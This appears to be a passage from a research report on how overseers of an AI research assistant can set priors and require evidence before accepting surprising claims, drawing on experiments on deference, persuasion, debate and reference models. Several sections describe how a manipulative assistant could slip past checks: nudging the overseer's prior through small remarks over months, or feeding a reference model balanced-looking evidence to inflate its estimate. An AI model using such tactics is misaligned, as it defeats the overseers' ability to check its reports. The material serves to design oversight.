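A low prior can also reflect the overseer's ignorance. When 90 students tried out the two-choice questions for Jones and colleagues' experiments, they got 47% right, about what guessing would get, but were 64% confident on average. On one question, only 19% were right. The researchers deliberately wrote questions that people find difficult, but a system that knows more than its overseer will often make claims about subjects the overseer finds difficult.

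An overseer's ignorance makes true claims harder to establish. If the pharmacologist's estimate of 1 in 10 is the better one, the overseer requires a claim to pass the earlier replication four times when two would be enough. This lowers the chance that a true claim passes every time from 64% to 41%.

People also judge evidence by whether they like where it leads. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) separates this from the effect of a prior. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on politically charged topics such as crime and gun laws, giving for each a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Since they had rated both directions equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about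 which source it came from.

They nevertheless rated messages that suited their political party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. They even trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. If the ratings centered on 50%, a 9-point gap would be about half a bit, much less than the drug claim's 10 bits of surprise. But an overseer would count the prior only once and could apply this bias to every new result. After four replications, an unwelcome claim would be about 2 bits behind an equally well-supported welcome one.

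An AI system that works with the overseer for months could also change the overseer's prior before making its claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was better than expert human persuaders at changing attitudes. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs, for up to 21 days, and never made them more confident. Those results concern politics, but if the overseer is fairly sure that the drug doesn't work, the assistant would need to lower that confidence.

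Suppose that, over many conversations, the assistant raises the overseer's prior for the drug claim from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 without providing any real evidence. It could do this through small remarks, none surprising enough to call for a check. The overseer will then accept the claim on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 931 and believe it is 95% likely to be true. With the original prior, the same evidence would make the claim only 48% likely.

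### How surprise affects trust in the source

A prior that is too low can also damage the overseer's trust in an honest assistant. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In it, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose the overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant is reliable, asks whether the drug works, and hears "yes." There are three ways this could happen:

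- The drug works and the assistant is reliable: 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008
- The drug works and an unreliable assistant happens to say yes: 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001
- The drug does nothing and an unreliable assistant happens to say yes: 0.999 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0999

A single answer cuts the overseer's estimate of the probability that the assistant is reliable from 80% to 0.8%. With the pharmacologist's prior of 1 in 10, the estimate would fall only to 44%. If the drug does work, the overseer has rejected a true claim and will probably discount whatever the assistant reports next.

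Real people react less sharply. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate the reliability of sources such as a nurse or a drug addict before and after reading a claim. Unexpected claims, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered the ratings by an average of 1.12 points on a 10-point scale, while expected claims raised them by 0.45. In a repeat with 79 other people, expected claims again raised the ratings, but unexpected ones lowered them by an average of only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

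In a third experiment, 416 people read one claim from a source and then rated how convincing they found a second, neutral one. The researchers never mentioned reliability. Participants rated the second claim 0.64 points less convincing if the first had been unexpected, even though nobody had told them the first was false.

It is often sensible to trust a source less because its claim is unexpected. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money, which makes people worry about the sender if it comes from a family member but suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) points out that people often have to judge sources this way because they can't find out whether a report was true. An overseer who can find out should respond to an unexpected claim by checking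 the assistant's work, and wait for the result before marking down its record.

### When people defer instead of doubting

A prior protects the overseer only if they stick to it, and people working with AI often don't. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Recchia and colleagues studied such deference in two experiments.

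In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI model helping them was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model (GPT-3.5) had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model, and then gave a new probability. Before the conversation, half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

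Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% with the model's help, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its original answer. The average probability they gave that answer rose from 53% to 81%. They multiplied the odds of that answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones but still moved toward the wrong ones.

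People who had read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% versus 69%). They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Offering half the participants a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant got the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer after all. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. A deceptive system that stayed consistent would be much harder to catch.

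Some deference was justified. A source that is right three times in four on two-choice questions provides a likelihood ratio of 3, and participants multiplied the odds by 3.8 on average. But a ratio of 3 would raise the probability of the drug claim only from 0.1% to 0.3%. None of the experiment's questions involved a claim nearly as surprising, so the results can't show whether people would defer less when they should. Overseers who get used to deferring on ordinary questions might also defer on surprising ones.

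The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each, they recorded a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 that was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, but these didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without.

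Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer, whether or not it bore on the conclusion. Their research helped participants somewhat, since they moved further toward right answers than wrong ones.

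Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen one. Two others did very badly, and ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's score. But the result fits the researchers' broader warning that knowing, or just guessing, what a system claims can bias evaluators before they check anything. For instance, someone asked to verify that an AI system is safe may already assume that it is.

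### Debates before judges with strong beliefs

Hearing both sides may help overseers who start with strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges first recorded their own answer and confidence. In some sessions, one GPT-4o adviser then argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. In others, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers.

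A single adviser who contradicted a judge changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when the adviser was right and 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong. A judge's change of mind was therefore evidence that the adviser was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, or a little over half a bit. When the adviser supported a judge's mistake, the judge kept it 81% of the time.

Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61% to 60%. Judges with mainstream beliefs went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 9% of debates. Among judges who were confident and wrong, debate corrected 33% and a single adviser corrected 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate may therefore be better at protecting a sound belief than at correcting a mistaken one.

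*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. With a single adviser, accuracy was near 50%.

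Weaker AI judges were less dependable. When the researchers gave false beliefs to Claude Sonnet 4, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. An overseer who gave their own beliefs to an AI judge might make those beliefs harder to correct.

### Recording the prior and using a panel

An overseer can limit the assistant's influence by writing down a prior before seeing the claim, as participants did in all these experiments. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) recommends that companies using Bayesian methods specify and justify their priors in the trial protocol.

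An overseer usually doesn't know in advance what an assistant will claim, but they could record a prior for a class of claims, such as an estimate of the share of approved drugs that would slow this disease. Or a colleague could mix the assistant's claim into a list of similar ones and ask the overseer for a probability for each, without revealing which came from the assistant. Hiding the source would also reduce the bias Recchia and colleagues describe. To guard against gradual influence, the people who set the prior should have little contact with the assistant. Both methods are inferences from these experiments, so an overseer would need to try them out first.

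Recording a prior lets the overseer find out later if it was wrong. The FDA guidance warns about "prior-data conflict," which occurs when results are clearly inconsistent with the prior. If an overseer gives 200 claims a prior of 1 in 1,000 each and thorough checks show that ten are true, the priors were much too low.

A panel can help when its members make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues had groups vote after a debate, accuracy rose from 43% to 63%, or from 46% to 65% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. In three-member panels of identical AI judges, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer more often (26% of the time) than a wrong one (18%) during discussion. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. A panel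 should therefore be varied, and its members should record their priors separately before they talk.

Experts can also share a mistake. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* looks back at a trial of pyrimethamine as a preventive drug, which the experts had expected to work well. If the trial's monitors had used those expectations as a prior, they would probably have stopped the trial later than with the data alone.

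### Skeptics and enthusiasts

When experts disagree about a treatment, clinical statisticians can analyze the same data with a skeptical prior, which treats a large benefit as unlikely, and an enthusiastic prior, which assumes that the treatment works. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that each is most useful for deciding whether to stop a trial early. Researchers ask whether good early results would convince a skeptic, or whether bad ones would make an enthusiast give up on the treatment. A completed trial should have enough data to convince both.

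The FDA guidance suggests a skeptical prior when several closely related drugs have failed, a situation much like the drug claim's. It also says that skeptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

Suppose a skeptic on the panel gives the drug claim a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and an enthusiast gives it 1 in 10. The overseer could accept the claim once the evidence should make the skeptic 95% confident, and abandon it once the evidence should bring the enthusiast below 1%. Four passes in a row on the earlier replication test would be enough to accept the claim. Two failures in a row would bring the enthusiast down to about 0.5%, low enough to abandon it. The skeptic starts below 1%, so using the skeptic's prior for both decisions would end the investigation before the first test.

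Convincing skeptics takes more data. *Bayesian analysis of a mastitis control plan*, a study of a plan to control udder infections in cattle, simulated larger trials and found that a skeptical vet would gradually be persuaded as the data grew. If many vets are skeptical, researchers need to plan a bigger trial from the start.

### What prior would make the evidence sufficient?

Instead of agreeing on a prior, people can start from the evidence and work backward. *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005* (2018) traces this approach, known as reverse-Bayes analysis, to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Rearranging the earlier formula for required evidence, with q again as the desired confidence, gives the lowest prior for which the evidence is sufficient:

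required prior = q / [q + (1 − q) × likelihood ratio]

Two independent passes of the drug replication give a likelihood ratio of 256. With q = 0.95, the required prior is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 256), or about 7%. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

| Evidence for the drug claim | Likelihood ratio | Prior required for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 16 | 54% |
| Two passes with shared errors | 21 | 48% |
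| Two independent passes | 256 | 7% |
| Four independent passes | 65,536 | 1 in 3,450 |

After two independent passes, the overseer and the pharmacologist only have to decide whether the drug's prior chance of working was at least 7%, so they no longer need to agree on an exact figure. The pharmacologist, who started at 10%, should accept the claim, but the overseer should not. After four passes, both should accept it.

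The same method works for the size of an effect. Suppose a trial's estimate is z standard errors from zero. A skeptical prior centered on zero pulls the estimate toward zero. The prior is just strong enough to make the result unconvincing at the 95% level when its variance is g times the variance of the estimate, where:

g = 1 / (z²/1.96² − 1)

*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) gives an example where g is 0.39, corresponding to a z of about 3.7. Only someone who was already quite sure that any effect was small could dismiss that result. For a borderline result with a z of 2.2, g is about 3.9, so even someone with a vague skeptical prior could dismiss it.

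*p-Values for Credibility* (2017) applies the method to a published finding on complete pain relief at 48 hours. A skeptic could remain unconvinced only if they had been 95% sure beforehand that the treatment multiplied the chance of relief by between 0.55 and 1.83. A doctor can judge whether that belief is reasonable without using Bayesian statistics.

A replication can then test the skeptic's position. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) first finds a prior skeptical enough to make the original result unconvincing. It then compares how well that prior predicts the replication with how well an advocate who accepts the original result would predict it. In the drug example, the assistant would be the advocate.

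An overseer who likes a claim could decide, after seeing that a 7% prior is required, that 7% had seemed about right all along. Recording the prior beforehand makes this harder. If the recorded prior is 1 in 1,000, two independent passes fall short of the required evidence by a factor of about 74, or roughly 6 bits. The overseer can then ask the assistant for the missing evidence or explain in writing why the original prior was too low.

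## Can a reference model's expectations define surprise better?

The overseer could get a second prior from a reference model, a separate AI model whose probabilities measure how surprising a claim is. A good one will have learned from far more medical research than the overseer has read. It has no history of conversations with the assistant, and the overseer can ask it about thousands of claims in the same way. This avoids some of the ignorance, bias and gradual influence that can distort a person's prior. But the overseer first needs a way to get a meaningful probability from the model.

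### Three ways to read a prior

One method measures surprise by the probability of the text, which is the product of the probabilities the reference model gives each word. Suppose the drug claim takes 12 words and the model gives each one a probability of 1/8. The sentence would then have 36 bits of surprise, equivalent to a prior of about 1 in 69 billion. A 20-word version of the same claim, with the same probability per word, would have 60 bits.

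As with the KL penalty, most of those bits reflect the wording rather than the claim. There are many ways to say that a drug slows a disease, and the model divides its probability among them. Researchers have tried to combine word probabilities into a single score for a claim. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, note that these scores often don't capture the model's uncertainty about the claim itself, and that the probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

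The overseer could instead ask the reference to state a probability. This removes most of the effect of wording, and the model can give a number as low as 1 in 1,000. But in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which models hedged toward 50% on yes-or-no forecasts. Hedging matters a lot when the prior should be low. If the reference gives 5% for a claim that deserves 0.1%, the likelihood ratio required for 95% confidence falls from 18,981 to 361.

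A model's stated probabilities can also contradict each other. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test for this with imaginary bets in *FROM PROMPTS TO POSTERIORS*. Suppose a model gives 60% and 50% chances to two outcomes that can't both happen. By its own figures, it should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that can never return more than $1. They ask related questions both within one conversation and in separate ones.

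An overseer could run a similar test on the reference model. It should never assign a higher probability to "the drug slows the disease by at least 20%" than to "the drug slows the disease." If it does, at least one of the probabilities is wrong, although consistent probabilities can be wrong too.

In the third method, the overseer asks the reference model many times whether the claim is true or false and counts the answers. AutoDiscovery, a research system, uses this method on a large scale.

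### AutoDiscovery

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built a system that explores datasets without a research question from a person. AI agents propose hypotheses, write code to test them and analyze the results. The system then steers the search toward areas that have produced surprises. It measures surprise as follows:

1. Before the test, a model answers *n* times whether the hypothesis is true. If *k* of the answers are "true," the system represents the prior as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible probability is. The average of this curve is (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*).
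2. The agents test the hypothesis on the data.
3. The model answers *n* more times with the results in front of it, and the system adds these answers to the first set to get a second curve.
4. If the average has moved from one side of 50% to the other, the system counts the result as a surprise. The KL divergence between the two curves measures its size.

Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the test and 28 times out of 30 afterward. The average rises from 7/32, or 22%, to 35/62, or 56%, so the result counts as a surprise.

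Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. To see whether these also surprised people, the researchers had three annotators with master's degrees or doctorates in technical fields rate each hypothesis. The annotators were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had found surprising. When the search instead asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, that figure was only 11%. An overseer should therefore be wary of simply asking a reference model whether a claim is surprising.

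The 67% result doesn't show that AutoDiscovery's priors would suit the escalation rule. AutoDiscovery rewards surprise that it finds after testing a hypothesis. An escalation rule needs the prior before testing, to set how much testing to require. The rule also gives surprising claims no extra reward. Agreement about which results changed a belief is also weak evidence of whether a prior should be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

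The sampling method can't produce a very low prior anyway. With the 30 samples the researchers took from GPT-4o, the lowest possible average is 1/32, or about 5 bits of surprise, and the drug claim would need a likelihood ratio of only 589. With the 8 samples they took from OpenAI's o4-mini, the lowest average is 1/10 and the required ratio falls to 171. The model would have to answer "false" 998 times in a row to bring the average down to 1 in 1,000.

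More samples might not solve the problem. A model that assigns a claim a 20% probability could reasonably answer "false" every time, since false is the better guess. The count would then measure how consistently the model answers "false", not how improbable the claim is.

The formula also limits how far a result can move the average. If all 30 answers are "false" before the test and all 30 are "true" afterward, the average ends at 50%, however strong the experiment was. That shift is large enough to count as a surprise, but an overseer who used this average could never accept such a claim at 95% confidence. The rule needs a prior from the reference and a separate likelihood ratio for the evidence.

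Agarwal and colleagues found that surprises came more often from data failing to support a hypothesis the model had rated likely than from data supporting one it had rated unlikely. This suggests that a model can overestimate how likely plausible hypotheses are. Using such a model as the reference would mean requiring too little evidence for those hypotheses.

### Should the reference learn from earlier findings?

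Suppose the overseer has already confirmed that three closely related drugs slow the disease. The claim that a fourth does too now has a better than 1-in-1,000 chance of being true, but a frozen reference model, which nobody updates, would still assign it the old probability.

The original AutoDiscovery had this problem because it asked the model for each prior without showing it what the search had already found. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (June 2026), Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues tried updating the priors. Before asking GPT-5-mini about a hypothesis, they showed it the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, each with a score for how strongly the experimental evidence supported it. They counted a result as surprising if it moved the average belief by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

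With frozen priors, a run of 200 hypotheses produced about 85 surprises on average. Updating the priors reduced this by about 32, or 37%. It eliminated 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, because earlier findings sometimes moved the prior in the wrong direction. Showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings worked slightly better than showing it all of them.

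Experts in neuroscience and social science also reviewed some of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had found surprising. They judged that earlier results already largely implied 13 of 44 in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). A frozen reference therefore exaggerates surprise, though perhaps by less than the 37% reduction suggests. The samples are small, and the experts applied a different test from the model's.

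For the escalation rule, a frozen reference mostly leads to unnecessary checks. An updated one can spread mistakes. Suppose the assistant builds up to the drug claim through five findings, and the overseer accepts each at 95% confidence. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

0.95⁵ = 77%

A reference model that treated all five findings as certain would give the drug claim too high a prior. Telling the model how well supported each finding is, as the researchers did, should reduce this problem, unless the overseer has overestimated that support.

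An overseer could keep both a frozen reference, as a fixed point of comparison, and an updated one that learns only from findings that have passed thorough checks. If the frozen reference gave the drug claim a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the updated one gave it 1 in 5, the difference in log-odds would be about 8 bits. The overseer would then know how much of the case for the claim depended on earlier findings and could recheck those first.

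### How well do models predict research results?

A reference model is useful only if it can tell likely results from unlikely ones. Researchers have tested this by asking models to predict the results of real experiments, and how well the models do varies a lot by field.

Models have predicted the results of social science experiments well. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the responses of a representative sample of Americans, then predicted each effect by comparing the simulated groups. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. They remained accurate for studies that had not appeared when the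 model's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering published results. On a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of combined expert forecasts.

GPT-4 was better at predicting which effects would be larger than at predicting their size. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, the model overestimated effects by a factor of about two, as did human forecasters. A reference model with this bias would underestimate how surprising a claim of a large effect is.

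Predicting the results of AI research has been harder for models without special training. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. Standard models did no better than guessing. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers, it was right 77% of the time. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time.

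Training on past results can matter more than a model's general ability. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a small model trained on similar comparisons scored 77.1%, while the much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1%. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that two fairly small models, after training on past experiments, made predictions closer to people's real responses than GPT-4o's were. An overseer with records of past drug trials might therefore do better to train a specialized reference model than to ask the most capable general model.

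A predictor that is right 77% of the time on two-way choices gives a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3, or less than 2 bits of evidence. Such a predictor can help an overseer choose which claims to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

Bansal and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. They ran 288 proposed code changes from eight machine-learning competitions and kept the 269 with usable results. Five models saw the code, its current score and the proposed change, then predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the size of the changes. The weakest, Kimi K3, was right about the direction 69% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 13% of the variation.

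Performance also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 accounted for 94% of the variation on a task about classifying toxic comments, but 39% on one about identifying dog breeds. An overseer who tested a reference model on one kind of claim could easily be wrong about how well it handled another.

The natural sciences have produced the most mixed results. In an older test with neuroscience studies, models were right 81.4% of the time and human experts 63.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. SciPredict, by Sehwag and colleagues, is a harder test with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many of the questions require a number or a written answer instead of a choice. Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

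The experts and the models rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' ratings were a much better guide to their own accuracy than the models' ratings were. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

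This is a serious weakness in a reference, because the overseer needs to know when to trust its prior. But the experts' ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right, so a person who can't predict a result may still be able to judge whether a model's prediction is worth using. Newer models may also be better at judging their own predictions.

None of these studies tested claims as improbable as the drug claim. Doing so would take a lot of data, because an overseer might need to resolve hundreds of such claims before noticing even a tenfold error in the priors.

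### Shared errors, weaker references and planted material

The assistant and the reference model may have learned from the same papers. If journals mostly publish studies in which old drugs seem to work against new diseases, both models will assign such claims too high a probability, so their agreement would add little evidence. Suppose this leads the reference model to give the drug claim a prior of 0.2 when 0.001 would be right. The overseer would then require a likelihood ratio of only 76 to reach 95% confidence in the claim, but with the correct prior, evidence of that strength would make it only about 7% likely to be true.

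Choosing a reference model from another developer may not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues tested five models from four developers, and all five underestimated large changes. Models can also share gaps in what people have studied or written about. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 319 field experiments with about 78% accuracy overall, but did worse on studies about gender and on those outside Western countries.

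There may be less reason to worry that a reference model from the same family as the assistant might favor the assistant's ideas because it would have come up with similar ones. Bansal and colleagues looked for this kind of self-preference and found none. On average, models were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were. A reference model from the same family could still share the assistant's mistakes about the world.

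If the reference is much weaker than the assistant, the assistant might also have to provide more evidence for the same true claim. When a change in Bansal and colleagues' experiment improved a score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2, and Kimi K3, the weaker model, about 0.5. A true report of the full improvement would therefore be further from the weaker model's prediction. An ignorant overseer creates the same problem. A stronger reference would reduce it, but the overseer might find that model as hard to evaluate as the assistant.

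Anyone who controls the text given to a reference model may be able to change its prior. In a February 2026 addition to the AutoDiscovery paper, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. Its sampled answers averaged 0.96. After they added 25 "facts" that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, the average fell to 0.51.

If the two sets of facts were equally strong, they should have canceled out and left the odds near 24 to 1. Instead, the model gave its earlier belief almost no weight. AutoDiscovery's own formula would have done better but would still have changed the belief too much. If half of 30 new answers were "true," the average would fall to about 0.74.

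An assistant could exploit this in the opposite direction. If the reference model saw the assistant's report before giving its prior, 50 paragraphs of balanced-looking evidence might raise its estimate of a claim from very improbable to even odds. The overseer would then ask for far less evidence, although the report had established nothing.

Newer models can update more reliably when they reason first and can run code. Filbry and colleagues tested models on Twenty Questions and on an invented world of proteins, where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities after each experiment. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning and code, they did much better and came close to the right answer even when no exact formula existed. But in the protein world, the rules linking each protein to its test results were known. A reference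 model reading an assistant's report would first have to decide whether the results were real and how strong they were, and calculating correctly wouldn't protect it from invented evidence.

It is probably safest to record the reference model's prior, like the overseer's own, before the model sees any of the assistant's evidence. Someone other than the assistant could write a short, neutral statement of the claim and ask for a probability in several wordings. The overseer should choose any background material. In SciPredict, background chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it.

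The overseer can also try to mislead the reference before relying on it. Wen and colleagues added the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to descriptions of the losing ideas. This had little effect on their trained system. They also found at most a slight bias toward newer or longer ideas. Passing a fixed set of tests is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reference would resist an assistant that had thousands of chances to learn what influences its judgments.

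### Combining the priors

Suppose the overseer records a prior of 0.001 for the drug claim, and the reference gives it 0.2. The overseer's prior still calls for a likelihood ratio of 18,981 to reach 95% confidence. The reference's prior calls for only:

19 × 0.8/0.2 = 76

Counting the earlier replication, the overseer's prior has had four passes in a row and the reference's has had two. None of the studies above tested a way to combine priors like these, so each of the following rules is supported only by argument.

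The most cautious rule is to use the lower of the two priors, which gives the higher surprise. A manipulative assistant would then have to raise both priors to get a claim accepted on weaker evidence. But the rule also lets ignorance on the part of either the overseer or the reference model delay acceptance of a true claim. In the drug example, the overseer's prior is lower, so the reference model's prior has no effect.

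If the reference was right, that caution led the overseer to ask for two unnecessary passes, making a true claim more likely to fail one. If the overseer was right but used the reference's prior, they would accept the claim after two passes, when it was only about 20% likely to be true. Using the higher surprise is therefore better when accepting a false claim would be much worse than delaying a true one.

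Another rule is to investigate when the two priors disagree. Here they differ by about 8 bits in log-odds. An overseer might require an explanation for any gap of more than 3 bits before anyone pays for a replication. Perhaps the reference model has learned about successful trials of related drugs, which the overseer can look up, or the overseer may know about an unpublished trial in which this drug failed.

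The SciPredict results suggest asking an expert how predictable the question is, since the experts' ratings helped identify when models were right. If nobody can explain the gap between the two priors, the overseer can fall back on the lower one. This rule doesn't help when both priors are wrong in the same way, because they won't disagree.

The success rate of similar claims can expose a shared error. Suppose the overseer has chosen 400 of the assistant's past claims about repurposed drugs at random, checked them thoroughly and found that 6 were true. The formula that AutoDiscovery uses for its samples gives an estimated prior of:

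(1 + 6)/(2 + 400) = 1.7%

The drug claim then needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,070, or three passes in a row. This prior comes from how earlier claims turned out, so it doesn't depend on the overseer's beliefs about the drug or the reference model's predictions.

| Prior used for the drug claim | Value | Required likelihood ratio | Passes needed | Chance that a true claim passes every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
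| Reference's prior | 20% | 76 | 2 | 64% |
| Simple average of the two priors | 10% | 170 | 2 | 64% |
| Success rate of similar audited claims | 1.7% | about 1,070 | 3 | 51% |
| Lower of the two priors | 0.1% | 18,981 | 4 | 41% |

Splitting the difference between the priors is risky because the higher prior accounts for almost all of a simple average. An assistant that influenced only the reference would therefore achieve most of the intended effect.

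The success rate has to come from closely similar claims. Drugs for infections might succeed more often than drugs for dementia, and a rate that mixed the two would be wrong for both. The rate already reflects how reliable the assistant's reports are, because it counts only claims the assistant chose to make. An overseer who used it as the prior and then counted the new report as further evidence would count the assistant's reliability twice.

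Small samples can also make the formula's prior far too high. If the overseer had checked only 20 claims and found none true, the formula would give a prior of 1/22, or 4.5%. Old results also become less relevant as training changes the assistant. An overseer with few results could start with the lower of the two priors, then rely more on the success rate as recent audits accumulate.

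## When should an overseer check a claim, reject it or leave it open?

Under the escalation rule, an overseer needs more evidence for the drug claim than for almost anything else the assistant reports, even though the claim is almost certainly false. Paying for that evidence could waste money that might instead settle many claims with about even odds of being true.

### The case for rejecting improbable claims unchecked

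*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection a mathematical form. In its model, an overseer has two ways to check a claim. A weak check, such as a rating by another AI model, gives the claim a score between 0 and 1. A strong check, such as an expert's inspection, requires far more resources but settles whether the claim is correct. After seeing the score, the overseer can accept the claim, reject it or use the strong check.

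They assume that the score is calibrated, so 80% of the claims that score 0.8 are true. Let the strong check cost 1, and measure everything else in the same unit. If accepting a false claim costs *a* and rejecting a true one costs *b*, the expected costs for a claim with score *w* are:

- strong check: 1
- accept unchecked: a × (1 − w)
- reject unchecked: b × w

Under the best policy, the overseer always chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. The overseer rejects claims that score below 1/b, accepts those above 1 − 1/a and runs the strong check on those in between. If mistakes do so little harm that 1/b is higher than 1 − 1/a, the strong check is never worth running.

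Kiyani and colleagues put weights on two error rates, the share of false claims that the overseer accepts and the share of true claims that the overseer rejects. They get *a* by dividing the first weight by the fraction of all claims that are false, and *b* by dividing the second by the fraction that are true. If half of all claims are true and both weights are 4, *a* and *b* are both 8, so checking is worthwhile only for scores between 0.125 and 0.875.

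| Score | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Cost of accepting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 1 | 7.99 | Reject |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1 | 7.6 | Reject |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Check |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 1 | 0.4 | Accept |

The drug claim belongs in the top row. The loss from checking it is 125 times the expected loss from rejecting it. Checking becomes the better choice only when *b* reaches 1,000, which requires raising the weight on missed truths from 4 to 500.

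An overseer who paid to check every surprising claim would therefore waste most of the budget. The escalation rule doesn't require this, because it sets only how much evidence a claim needs for acceptance, not whether anyone should look for that evidence or who should pay. The theorem partly answers those questions by showing that a very improbable claim is worth the overseer's money only if it would be very valuable if true or is cheap to check.

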